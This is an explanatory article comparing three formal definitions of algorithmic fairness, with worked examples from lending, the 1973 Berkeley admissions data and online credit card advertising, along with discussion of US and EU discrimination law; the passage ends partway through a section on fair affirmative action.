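# Counterfactual fairness, conditional demographic parity and fairness through awareness: what each assumes about group membership

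## Three definitions of a fair decision and what each asks about group membership

Algorithmic fairness is the part of computer science that studies whether statistical models treat people fairly. These models score loan applicants, shortlist candidates for jobs and university places, and estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Researchers have proposed many conflicting formal definitions of fairness for such models, and three of them rest on different ideas of what it means to belong to a group. Conditional demographic parity compares groups among people who share some permitted characteristic. Fairness through awareness compares individuals with one another. Counterfactual fairness compares a person with the same person in an imagined world where they belonged to another group.

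### A lender's score

Suppose that a bank uses a model to decide on personal loans. The bank fits the model to its files on past borrowers to predict repayment. The model scores each new application, and the bank lends to everyone whose score clears a cut-off. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, a survey by Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), lists the usual inputs: credit history, the purpose and size of the loan, employment, income, housing, address, age, gender and marital status.

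Most of the notation here comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017). A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law or an ethical rule forbids discrimination. A person's value of A is their group membership, and two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, are enough for most purposes. X is everything else on the application. Y is the outcome the bank cares about, 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the bank's decision, 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal.

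The outcome Y may reflect prejudice even when it is recorded accurately. Kusner and colleagues describe a world in which a prejudiced employer turns away a qualified person, who then becomes more likely to default on a loan. The bank records the default correctly, and a model that fits such records will rate the person's whole group as a poor risk. The mathematics also does not settle which characteristics count as protected. Kusner and colleagues take these as given under any definition of fairness.

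### Deleting the protected attribute

The obvious safeguard is to remove the protected attribute, A, from the application form. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, and any rule that computes Ŷ from X alone satisfies it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) connects it with formal equality of opportunity, an old political ideal under which every position is open to everyone and the best qualified applicant gets it. The rule is easy to apply and check, and it seems impartial.

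Leaving race out of a model's inputs fails because other inputs carry the same information. In an invented example, 200 people apply to a bank for loans, 100 from each of two postcodes in a city with segregated housing. Of these applicants, 90 from the north and 10 from the south belong to group 1. The bank's files show more defaults in the north, so the model takes 40 points off every northern application. Although the bank has not recorded anyone's race, members of group 1 lose 36 points on average, while members of group 0 lose 4.

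A feature that partly reveals group membership, as the postcode does here, is called a proxy. Refusing service to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there is called redlining, and *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists it among the evils that a definition of fairness ought to rule out. Deleting the postcode as well would be of limited help. The paper points out that months or years of online activity can encode a person's group in many places at once without anybody noticing, and it cites an informal study that predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook.

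A proxy can arise without anyone intending to discriminate. Makhlouf and colleagues describe how St George's Hospital Medical School built a program to screen applicants based on earlier human decisions. The human screeners had rejected applications with mistakes in English. Non-native speakers made more of those mistakes, so the program came to link birthplace and address with rejection, and the link persisted after the applicants' English had improved.

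Carey and Wu also object that formal equality of opportunity takes people's qualifications as given. This objection would hold even if no proxy existed. Income and credit history partly reflect advantages that people had before they applied, and winning one competition makes the next one easier to win.

Deleting A can even create unfairness where there was none. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and are also more likely to prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, for reasons unrelated to how they drive. An insurer that prices on colour alone will charge that race more, although its members have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that uses both colour and race can avoid this. In the simplest version, X is the preference for red cars, A is race, U is aggression, which the insurer cannot observe, and X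 = A + U. Accidents depend only on U, which the insurer can recover exactly by calculating X − A, but only if it knows the driver's race.

### Equal approval rates

If blindness will not do, one can look at results instead. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar means "among people with". A bank that approves 60% of group 0 must approve 60% of group 1. Many people who apply the test allow some slack. Carey and Wu describe a common version that follows the "four-fifths rule" of American discrimination law, under which the bank would have to approve at least 48% of group 1.

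Equal approval rates give an individual applicant little protection. The bank could choose borrowers carefully from group 0 and at random from group 1, and the rates would still match. Demographic parity is also demanding for the bank, since even a model that predicted repayment perfectly would violate it if the two groups repaid at different rates. Some researchers instead compare the model's error rates across groups, which became the issue in a dispute over pretrial detention in Broward County, Florida. The three definitions below take other approaches.

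### The three definitions

Conditional demographic parity holds when groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate among people who share the same value of a permitted explanatory variable, R:

P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, A = 1), for every value r

Suppose R is income, and the bank approves 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners in both groups. If half of group 0 but only a fifth of group 1 are high earners, the overall approval rates are 55% and 40%, and the bank still passes. Whether it passes depends on the choice of R. No formula can make that choice, so someone has to decide that income is a legitimate reason for different outcomes and that, say, a postcode is not. Conditioning can also make a gap between groups disappear or change direction, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

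Fairness through awareness requires that people who are similar for the task get similar chances of each outcome:

D(M(i), M(j)) ≤ d(i, j), for every two people i and j

Here d is the similarity metric, which measures how different two people are for a particular decision, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1. M(i) is the bank's lottery for applicant i, meaning the probability of each outcome, and D measures how far apart two lotteries are. With only two outcomes and the simplest choice of D, that distance is the difference between the two chances of approval. If d(i, j) = 0.05 and one applicant has a 70% chance, the other must have a chance between 65% and 75%. This requirement is called a Lipschitz condition. A lottery avoids the problem with a strict cut-off, which would make approval certain for an applicant just above it and rejection certain for a nearly identical applicant just below.

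Dwork and colleagues took the word "awareness" in their title from the similarity metric, because the bank has to be aware of how alike two applicants are in the respects that matter for a loan. The name misleads people because, next to "fairness through unawareness", it seems to mean recording everybody's group and taking it into account. The metric may take group membership into account. Dwork and colleagues mention college admissions offices that add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups, which amounts to adjusting the metric. They also suspect that comparing people across groups will take human insight, while machine learning might handle comparisons within one group. But a metric that ignores A altogether also fits their framework.

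Counterfactual fairness holds when the decision about a person has the same distribution in the actual world and in a modelled world where that person's protected attribute was different:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a), for every decision y and every other group a′

Ŷ(a′) is the decision the applicant would have received had A been a′. The condition after the bar is the same on both sides because both describe one actual applicant, who belongs to group a and submitted application x. Nobody can observe what would have happened to that applicant in another group, so one needs causal inference and a causal model, which is a set of equations specifying which variables cause which. The model includes background variables, U, which are unobserved factors that nothing else in the model causes, such as how aggressively the insurer's customers drive.

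When A changes, U stays the same, but everything that A influences may change too. If race affects where people can live, the counterfactual applicant of another race may have a different postcode, and perhaps a different school and income. The bank's decision must stay the same after all of these changes.

### The lawyers' terms

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which people are treated differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule burdens one group more and its user cannot justify it. The bank's deduction for northern postcodes might count as disparate impact. If the bank had chosen the postcode as a stand-in for race, it would be disparate treatment. The US Supreme Court developed the idea of disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), which concerned hiring practices that shut out Black workers and had no demonstrable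 connection to job performance. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) recounts that intent did not matter. The Court has since accepted disparate impact claims under the statutes on housing and on age discrimination in employment.

It has never ruled on credit, where the law has just changed. Federal lending rules had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer credit in the United States, removed the test in a rule that took effect in July 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). On the Bureau's reading, a neutral criterion now violates the federal credit statute only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy to favour or disfavour a group. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims,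 according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit against the CFPB over its rule, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

The rough European counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination, though *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) presents them as other names for the American terms. Direct discrimination in EU law requires no intent, according to *It's complicated* (2025), an analysis of the EU's AI Act. In Britain, people outside the protected group who suffer the same disadvantage can also sue for indirect discrimination, which is one reason *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision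 Systems* (2024) calls the British concept broader than disparate impact.

The European wording also comes close to a counterfactual. Under Article 2 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), a bank discriminates directly if, on grounds of race or ethnic origin, it treats someone less favourably than it treats, has treated or *would treat* another person in a comparable situation. That other person may be hypothetical, but their situation must be comparable to the applicant's. Under counterfactual fairness, the applicant's situation may change along with the group.

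*A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) offers a way to relate legal categories to causal models. A direct effect of A on the decision corresponds to disparate treatment, and an effect through other variables corresponds to disparate impact. Under this mapping, counterfactual fairness forbids both. Its basic form has no exception for a legitimate business reason, whereas conditional demographic parity includes one through R.

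### Recording the group, using it, and saying what it is

The three definitions differ in whether they need a record of group membership, A. A bank that has never asked about race cannot compute approval rates by race, so conditional demographic parity needs either a record or an estimate. Counterfactual fairness ordinarily needs a record because its causal model must be fitted to data that include A. Fairness through awareness needs one only if the people who write the metric want to use it. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, count missing data on protected attributes among the field's practical difficulties, for both training and auditing models.

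The bank may use A while building the model or while deciding on an applicant, or it may leave A to an auditor who checks the results afterwards. Regulators treat these uses differently, and their rules vary by attribute. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* generally forbids a lender to consider race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. It does allow the lender to use age directly in a statistically sound credit score, as long as applicants aged 62 or over fare at least as well as younger ones. Counterfactual fairness is hard to reconcile with a ban like the one on race. In the method that Kusner and colleagues propose, the bank estimates an applicant's background variables from both x and a, so it would have to enter the applicant's race into the calculation to reach a decision that does not depend on race.

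The three definitions also differ in what they take A to be. Tang and colleagues separate associative notions of fairness, which concern correlations between variables, from causal ones. Conditional demographic parity is associative. It uses A only as a label for sorting applicants into groups, and the calculation would work equally well with eye colour. In fairness through awareness, A is at most information that may help someone judge whether two applicants with different files are really alike. Counterfactual fairness requires A to be a cause, with effects on a person's address, schooling and income that a modeller can write down as equations. This is the strongest assumption of the three, because the sentence "had this applicant been of another race, the bank would have decided otherwise" must be true or false, and someone must be able to find out which.

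## Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973: conditional demographic parity

For the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate programmes. The women's rate was 78% of the men's, just below the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page that draws on a statistics textbook, points out that nobody had evidence that the men were better qualified. On its face, then, the gap looks like discrimination.

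Each department ran its own admissions, so the obvious next step was to find the departments that were turning women away. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), writing in *Science*, found few departments where the number of women admitted differed significantly from what one would expect, and about as many of these favoured women as favoured men. The six largest departments received over a third of all applications:

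| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments, by 20 percentage points in A, while men were admitted at a higher rate in C and E, by three and four points. Yet across all six departments combined, the men's rate was 15 points higher.

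The explanation is where people applied. More than half of the men (1,385 of 2,691) chose A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. Only 7% of the women (133 of 1,835) did. A group's overall rate is an average of the departments' rates for that group, weighted by where its members applied:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(R = r | A = a) × P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, A = a), summed over every department r

Here A is the applicant's sex, R is the department and Ŷ = 1 means admission. Demographic parity compares the overall admission rates of men and women. Conditional demographic parity compares their rates within each department, without taking into account how each sex's applications were distributed across departments.

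*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) allows R to be any combination of features, so an auditor could compare men and women who applied to the same department and had the same test score.

Berkeley is a standard example of Simpson's paradox, although the reversal was incomplete because men still had a slightly higher admission rate in two departments. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls such reversals mathematically unsurprising, since the rules of probability allow one group to have the higher rate in every department and the lower rate overall.

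One way to get a fair summary is to give both sexes the same weights. The University of Pennsylvania page uses each department's total number of applicants, so that A counts for 933 out of 4,526, B for 585, and so on:

Men: (0.62 × 933 + 0.63 × 585 + 0.37 × 918 + 0.33 × 792 + 0.28 × 584 + 0.06 × 714) / 4,526 = 39%

Women: (0.82 × 933 + 0.68 × 585 + 0.34 × 918 + 0.35 × 792 + 0.24 × 584 + 0.07 × 714) / 4,526 = 43%

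The women now lead by four points, but almost all of that lead comes from department A, which contributes 0.20 × 933 / 4,526, or 4.1 points. The differences in the other five departments cancel out. The calculation also applies the success rate of the 108 women who applied to A to a hypothetical 933, so it is weak evidence that these departments favoured women.

Read strictly, conditional demographic parity requires equal admission rates for men and women in every department, so Berkeley fails this test too, because department A's rates differed. If men and women had been equally likely to be admitted to A, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times. Auditors can allow some tolerance. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which deals with insurance, sets out a relaxed version that permits a bounded ratio between groups. Department A would fail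 even the four-fifths rule, because the men's rate was 76% of the women's, below the required 80%.

### Splitting a gap into two parts

At Berkeley the choice of department seemed to account for the whole gap, but in other cases it might account for only part of it. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders worked out how to measure the explained and unexplained parts separately in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011) and its journal version, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013). They objected to methods that forced overall acceptance rates to be equal. If women apply more often to the more selective programme, a university can equalise the overall rates only by favouring women within programmes.

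Their second example is an invented university with two programmes and 1,000 applicants of each sex:

| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computer science, women | Computer science, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 120 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) | 360 (45%) |
| Accepted at the corrected rate | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) | 320 (40%) |

The university accepts 410 men and 190 women, or 41% and 19%, a gap of 22 points. How much of this gap the choice of programme explains depends on what each programme's acceptance rate would have been without bias. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the average of the men's and women's rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates the university would have accepted 36% of the men (40 + 320) and 24% of the women (160 + 80). The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points of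 the gap and leaves 10 unexplained.

In general, if P*(r) is the corrected rate for programme r, the explained part is

Σ [P(R = r | men) − P(R = r | women)] × P*(r), summed over every programme r

which here is (0.2 − 0.8) × 20% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40% = 12 points. The unexplained part is whatever remains of the total gap.

The rates at which the programmes actually accepted people, 170 out of 1,000 for medicine and 430 out of 1,000 for computer science, already contain the bias. Most applicants to medicine are women, so the prejudice against women pulls its rate down to 17% and makes medicine look harder to enter than it is. Computer science looks easier to enter than it is because most of its applicants are men. Using 17% and 43% in the formula raises the explained part to 15.6 points and lowers the unexplained part to 6.4, so some of the discrimination by sex is wrongly counted as a difference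 between programmes.

The case for a plain average rests on a model of a biased committee. The committee scores every candidate on merit, adds a fixed amount to each man's score, subtracts the same amount from each woman's, and accepts everyone above a threshold. This changes the result only for people close to the threshold. If men and women within a programme are equally capable, the fraction of men admitted because of the bias roughly equals the fraction of women rejected because of it, so the unbiased admission rate lies about halfway between the men's and women's rates.

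Both assumptions are open to doubt, but they have little effect on the split in this example. Using the men's rates for everyone, or the women's, would also give 12 explained points, because the programmes' rates differ by 20 points for either sex. The number of places would be 700 at the men's rates, 600 at the average and 500 at the women's. Žliobaitė and colleagues say that a fixed threshold suits credit decisions, where a lender can accept everyone who qualifies, but that a university with limited places, like the one in their example, may do better to fix the number of admissions.

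The example becomes a complete case of Simpson's paradox if the four acceptance rates stay the same but the applications are swapped, so that 800 men and 200 women apply to medicine. The university then accepts 31% of the women and 29% of the men. Anyone who looked only at these totals would think it slightly favoured women, even though their acceptance rate is 10 points lower than men's in both programmes.

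### Local massaging

If the university trained a model on these records, deleting the applicants' sex would not remove the bias. Žliobaitė and colleagues simulated 10,000 men and 10,000 women and trained a decision tree on test score and programme alone. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. In one version, the two programmes had identical standards and the committee was biased only against women. The tree still disadvantaged applicants to the programme that women preferred. The effect disappeared only when sex and programme were unrelated.

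Requiring equal rates within each programme is not enough either. A model that accepted 17% of medicine applicants and 43% of computer science applicants, regardless of sex, would satisfy conditional demographic parity but preserve the old prejudice. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore also require the model's acceptance rate for each programme to match the corrected rate.

They meet both conditions by changing the training records with a procedure they call local massaging, "local" because it treats each programme separately. Within a programme, a preliminary model ranks the men and the women by how likely they were to be accepted. The procedure then relabels the men who only just got in as rejected, and the women who only just missed out as accepted, until both groups reach the corrected rate. The number of people relabelled in each group is the group's size times the difference between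 its acceptance rate and the corrected rate. In medicine this means 40 women (5% of 800) and 10 men (5% of 200), and in computer science 10 women and 40 men. After these 100 changes the records match the last row of the table, and the university can train its model on them. The procedure relabels people near the borderline because, under the model of the biased committee, bias could only have altered decisions there.

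Žliobaitė and colleagues tested the procedure on a sample of 15,696 people from the Adult dataset, a standard set of American income records. Methods that equalised the totals overcorrected, leaving men at a disadvantage compared with women of the same marital status. Local massaging brought the unexplained gap close to zero for nearly every explanatory variable they tried. It worked less well on Dutch census data, where sex was only weakly related to the other variables. Accuracy fell by at most 5%, but this figure is hard to interpret because they measured accuracy against the original decisions, and the predictions of a model that no longer discriminates should differ from some of those.

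### Who says which explanation is legitimate?

All of this depends on the explanatory variable R, which the method gives no way to choose. Žliobaitė and colleagues explicitly assume that the law or a domain expert has already named it. Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, also leave the choice to law or experts, and suggest education as a factor that might explain different recruitment rates for men and women.

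In the Adult data, the choice of explanatory variable greatly affects how much of the income gap between men and women counts as explained. If an auditor accepts "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife", a large part of the gap is explained. That is absurd because the variable is almost another name for sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues say so too, but leave the ruling to lawyers. Race explains none of the gap because it is almost unrelated to sex. Working hours fall between the two. They seem to Žliobaitė and colleagues a perfectly valid reason for different incomes, but someone who thinks women work shorter hours because they are left with the childcare may disagree.

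The number of permitted variables also matters, and *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes the two extremes. With no permitted variables, conditional demographic parity is simply demographic parity. With every variable permitted, it becomes fairness through unawareness, because any rule that ignores A treats people with identical files identically. The bank that took 40 points off every northern application would pass if postcode counted as a legitimate reason. As the list grows, fewer people share the same values, and once every applicant is unique there is nobody to compare them with, so no discrimination can be found. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore group people who are broadly similar, so someone must also decide how broad the groups should be.

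An institution that picks its own R therefore has much control over whether it passes. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, guidance from New York's financial regulator allows insurers to test for racial differences with or without control variables, so an insurer in effect chooses between two definitions of fairness. The paper proposes fixing a list of legitimate rating factors before anyone runs the test. This would stop an insurer from searching for controls that make a gap disappear, but someone would still have to decide which factors belong on the list. In Europe that would often be a judge. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) proposes a related measure, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for the courts to interpret.

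In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) consider what mix of people one should expect when a language model is asked to invent a character, such as an American chief executive. They argue that accurate figures on who currently holds a job cannot show that a model ought to reproduce them, because schooling, screening and discrimination all shape those figures. They draw a parallel with conditional demographic parity, which also needs an outside justification for the variables it conditions on. For instance, using the true outcome Y as the conditioning variable R would turn the definition into equalised odds, a rule about error rates, and no calculation could show that this was the right choice.

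So the main assumption, that someone outside the mathematics can say which R is legitimate, is only partly right. The answer is easy for "husband" and "wife" and harder for department. An auditor should compare applicants to the same department, because a historian and a chemist are not competing for the same place, but the university may still bear some responsibility for who applied where.

### Why women applied where they did

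Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found the admissions committees "quite fair on the whole" but blamed earlier stages of education. Departments that were easier to enter tended to require more undergraduate mathematics. They wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards more crowded, less well-funded fields that often led to worse jobs. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that people who use Berkeley to illustrate Simpson's paradox often leave this part out, and that the outcome can be unfair even if every admissions decision was sound.

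Departments may also have discouraged some women from applying. The UC Berkeley Academic Senate's *Report of the Subcommittee on the Status of Academic Women* (1970) found that women entered graduate programmes roughly in proportion to their formal applications. It also found that some departments told women the preferred candidate was "the highly intelligent young man", or that women had little chance because nobody expected them to finish the degree. Many women reported that someone had discouraged them before they applied, but the subcommittee admitted that it could not easily measure the effect.

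Conditional demographic parity cannot detect this kind of discrimination. Suppose a department would attract 100 men and 100 equally good women, but it lets the women know that they are unwelcome and 80 of them apply elsewhere. If it then admits half of the men and half of the remaining 20 women, the admission rates are equal. The 80 women are counted in other departments, and if those are harder to enter, the resulting overall gap will count as explained. A university could also satisfy the definition while cutting places in the departments women preferred, because the definition requires equal rates only within each department.

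*Handling Conditional Discrimination* guards against this only by assuming that all the discrimination in the historical records is direct, with none hidden in the explanatory variable. *Fair Enough?* (2023) makes the same condition explicit in causal terms. Department is a mediator, a variable through which sex affects admission, and conditional measures are appropriate when the mediator is legitimate. The Senate report makes it doubtful that Berkeley's departments met this condition in 1973.

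### A hidden common cause

Another objection applies even if nobody steered women toward particular departments. In the 1970s, the statistician William Kruskal pointed out to Bickel that a third factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both where people apply and whether they get in. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) adds technical skill in a particular subject as another example, and notes that most later discussions of Berkeley ignored the problem.

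An imaginary physics department receives applications from 100 men, half strong and half weak, and 50 women, all strong because weaker women did not dare apply. A fair committee that took 80% of strong candidates and 20% of weak ones would admit 50% of the men and 80% of the women. If the committee instead admits 50% of each group, it satisfies conditional demographic parity exactly but rejects 15 women it would have admitted had they been men. Equal rates can therefore be a sign of discrimination, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* also warns. By the same reasoning, the women's 20-point lead in department A may mean only that the women who applied there were unusually strong.

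Bhadane and colleagues asked what the Berkeley data can establish once one allows for such hidden causes. They assume that sex may affect the choice of department, that both may affect admission, and that some unobserved factor may influence department and admission together. They then ask whether the data could have arisen without any direct effect of sex on the decision. This is possible only if, for every department r,

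max P(R = r, Ŷ = 1 | A = a) + max P(R = r, Ŷ = 0 | A = a) ≤ 1

where each maximum is the larger of the values for men and for women. The first term concerns people who applied to r and got in, and the second those who applied to r and did not. A total above 1 would mean that no hidden factor of this kind could explain the figures and that sex must have played a direct part. The six Berkeley departments pass with near certainty. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from the available data, because a fair process could have produced them and so could an unfair one.

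The verdict is right, but Berkeley could hardly have failed this test. Department C received 12% of the men's applications and 32% of the women's, so its total could never exceed 0.44, and the other departments' limits are lower still. The data would have passed even if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman. One can always imagine a hidden trait that would lead a person to apply to one department as a man and another as a woman, and that suits the person only to the first, though no one would believe such a story. "Undecidable" therefore means only that one can learn little from a table of admissions when the hidden cause may take any form, so the two explanations need not be equally likely. Getting further would require the applicants' grades and test scores, or an argument about how strong the hidden cause could plausibly be.

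Even without a hidden cause, equal admission rates do not show that sex has no effect on decisions. Bhadane and colleagues construct a case that amounts to a committee tossing a coin for each applicant, where heads admits a man but rejects a woman, and tails does the reverse. Half of each sex gets in, but changing the applicant's sex would reverse every decision.

### A label for the auditor

Conditional demographic parity can miss that coin-tossing committee because it uses sex only as a label. Compiling the table of departments required that label, but the admissions committees could have worked from files without it, and an auditor could have added it afterwards.

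Local massaging requires applicants' sex in the historical records to calculate how many people to relabel. It also handles only one protected attribute with two values. The university can then train a model that doesn't use applicants' sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues mention a simpler alternative, with separate rankings and thresholds for men and women, which would require the sex of every new applicant.

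The definition requires no assumption about how being a woman affects an applicant's chances, which is much of its appeal to anyone who would rather not build a causal model. Choosing R does require causal assumptions. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* observes that conditioning on department makes sense only because one believes that department affects admission and is not merely correlated with it. An auditor who also calls department a legitimate explanation has taken a view on why men and women applied where they did, and the admissions table contains no evidence about that.

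## Credit card advertising online: fairness through awareness

In August 2010, the Wall Street Journal described how a tracking company called x+1 gathered data on people's browsing, location and shopping, then sorted each person into one of 66 market segments. "White Picket Fences", for example, meant parents aged 25 to 44 with some college education and a median household income of just over $50,000. Capital One, an American bank, used the segments to decide which credit card to show first-time visitors to its website.

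Dwork and colleagues used this case to motivate fairness through awareness because they worried about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers. Their rule compares individual visitors, whereas conditional demographic parity would compare groups of visitors with the same income, for example.

"Fairness Through Awareness" divides the work between two parties. The tracking company holds the data, and everyone has to trust it. The bank, which the paper calls the vendor, may have any aims, including improper ones. It tells the tracking company which visitors it would like to reach, and the tracking company complies only as far as a fairness condition allows.

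### From a metric to a lottery

The tracking company starts with a similarity metric, d, for this task. Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public and open to argument, and they expect it usually to be imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. Ideally it captures how alike two people truly are as borrowers, or failing that, society's best approximation. An advertiser looking for people with good credit and another looking for people with poor credit can use the same metric, because it does not determine who should see which card.

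Next, a randomised classifier, M, gives each visitor a lottery over the cards, subject to the Lipschitz condition. Some classifier always satisfies this, because the company can give everyone the same lottery. To choose among the permitted classifiers, the bank supplies a loss function, L(x, a), which is what it costs the bank to show card a to visitor x. The tracking company then solves this problem:

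minimise the average over visitors x of Σ M(x)(a) × L(x, a), summed over every card a

subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two visitors x and y

M(x)(a) is the chance that visitor x sees card a. The loss is linear in these chances, and we can write the constraints as linear inequalities, so minimizing the loss under these constraints is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

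Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo visit the site, and the bank can show each of them a premium or a basic card. The bank expects the premium card to earn $10 more than the basic card from Ana, $6 less from Ben and $8 less from Cleo. Under the metric, the distance is 0.1 between Ana and Ben, 0.3 between Ben and Cleo, and 0.4 between Ana and Cleo.

Without the condition, the bank would show the premium card to Ana alone and gain $10. The condition rules this out because Ana's and Ben's chances would differ by 100 percentage points, and the limit is 10. We can find the best permitted rule by raising Ana's chance from zero. Until it reaches 10%, Ben and Cleo can both stay at zero. Beyond that, Ben's chance has to rise too, staying ten points behind hers, but the bank still gains $10 on Ana for every $6 it loses on Ben. Beyond 40%, Cleo's chance would also have to rise, and the bank would lose $14 on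 Ben and Cleo for every $10 it gained on Ana. The best rule therefore gives Ana a 40% chance of seeing the premium card, Ben 30% and Cleo none, and the bank's expected gain is $2.20.

The expected loss on Ben could be a sound forecast or prejudice, and the program works the same way in either case. As long as the metric places Ben close to Ana, the bank cannot treat them very differently for any reason. But the bank's interests still affect the result. If the premium card lost only $2 on Cleo, the best rule would give the three visitors chances of 100%, 90% and 60%.

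The guarantee still holds if the bank chooses the card from the segment alone, because people with similar probabilities of being placed in each segment will also have similar probabilities of being shown each card. It no longer holds once the bank adds information of its own. The program is also hard to scale, since a million visitors form about 500 billion pairs, each with its own constraint. It covers only people whose records the company already has.

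The condition also doesn't account for what visitors want. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) shows that when people have different preferences, requiring similar outcomes can leave members of a protected minority with outcomes they like less. If two equally creditworthy visitors want different cards, one with air miles and one with a low interest rate, the condition requires the same lottery for both, which may show each the wrong card. The paper considers envy-freeness, a standard from the theory of fair division under which nobody prefers another person's outcome to their own.

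### Three ways to be unfair at equal rates

Dwork and colleagues give three examples of how someone could satisfy demographic parity and still treat individuals badly.

Their first example concerns a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while its less talented students go into finance. The pattern is reversed in the rest of the population. An organisation that wants talented people but knows only the majority's habits recruits finance students from both groups at equal rates, so it gets the minority's less talented students. Dwork and colleagues attribute the mistake to *ignoring* group membership, since a metric that took it into account could place the minority's engineering students close to the majority's finance students.

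"Fairness Through Awareness" gives another example, called a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that their failure will justify turning the group away later. In a milder version, the firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors without trying to find the best. The Lipschitz condition makes this harder because, if the metric places weak candidates from both groups close together, a firm that favours the minority's weak candidates must favour the majority's as well.

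The last example is subset targeting, in which an advertiser shows a product to members of a protected group who probably want it and to non-members who almost certainly do not. Members and non-members see the advertisement equally often, but a click on it suggests that the person belongs to the protected group. Parity for a group also does not protect a smaller group within it. An advertiser could observe parity for people with HIV and still refuse to do business with those who have AIDS.

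### How far apart two groups can end up

The Lipschitz condition does not mention groups, so it may or may not lead to equal rates. Dwork and colleagues worked out exactly how unequal the rates can get. Picture each group as a heap of earth spread over a map on which the metric sets the distances between people. The earthmover distance is the least work it takes to reshape one heap into the other, where work means the amount of earth multiplied by how far it has to travel:

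d_EM(group 0, group 1) = min Σ h(x, y) × d(x, y), summed over every x and y

Here h(x, y) is the share of earth moved from x to y, and the minimum is over all ways of turning one heap into the other. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap the condition allows between the groups' rates equals this distance.

Suppose visitors have either strong or weak credit, and the metric puts the two types 0.6 apart. If 70% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 have strong credit, half of the probability mass has to move 0.6 to make the two distributions match, so the earthmover distance is 0.3. This limits the gap between the groups' rates of getting the premium card to 30 percentage points. The bank could reach that limit by giving visitors with strong credit a 60% chance of the card and those with weak credit none, so that 42% of group 0 and 12% of group 1 would get it. If the metric put the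 two types only 0.1 apart, the gap could not exceed five percentage points.

The condition therefore guarantees parity only when the two groups are close under d. Whoever writes the metric decides how much inequality between groups is acceptable, much as whoever chooses the explanatory variable does under conditional demographic parity.

### Fair affirmative action

When two groups are far apart under the metric, someone who wants equal rates has to give something up. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which one person in ten belongs to the protected group. With 1,000 people, their proportions give this table:

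| | Weak credit | Strong credit |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 people) | 90 | 10 |
| Group 0 (900 people) | 90 | 810 |

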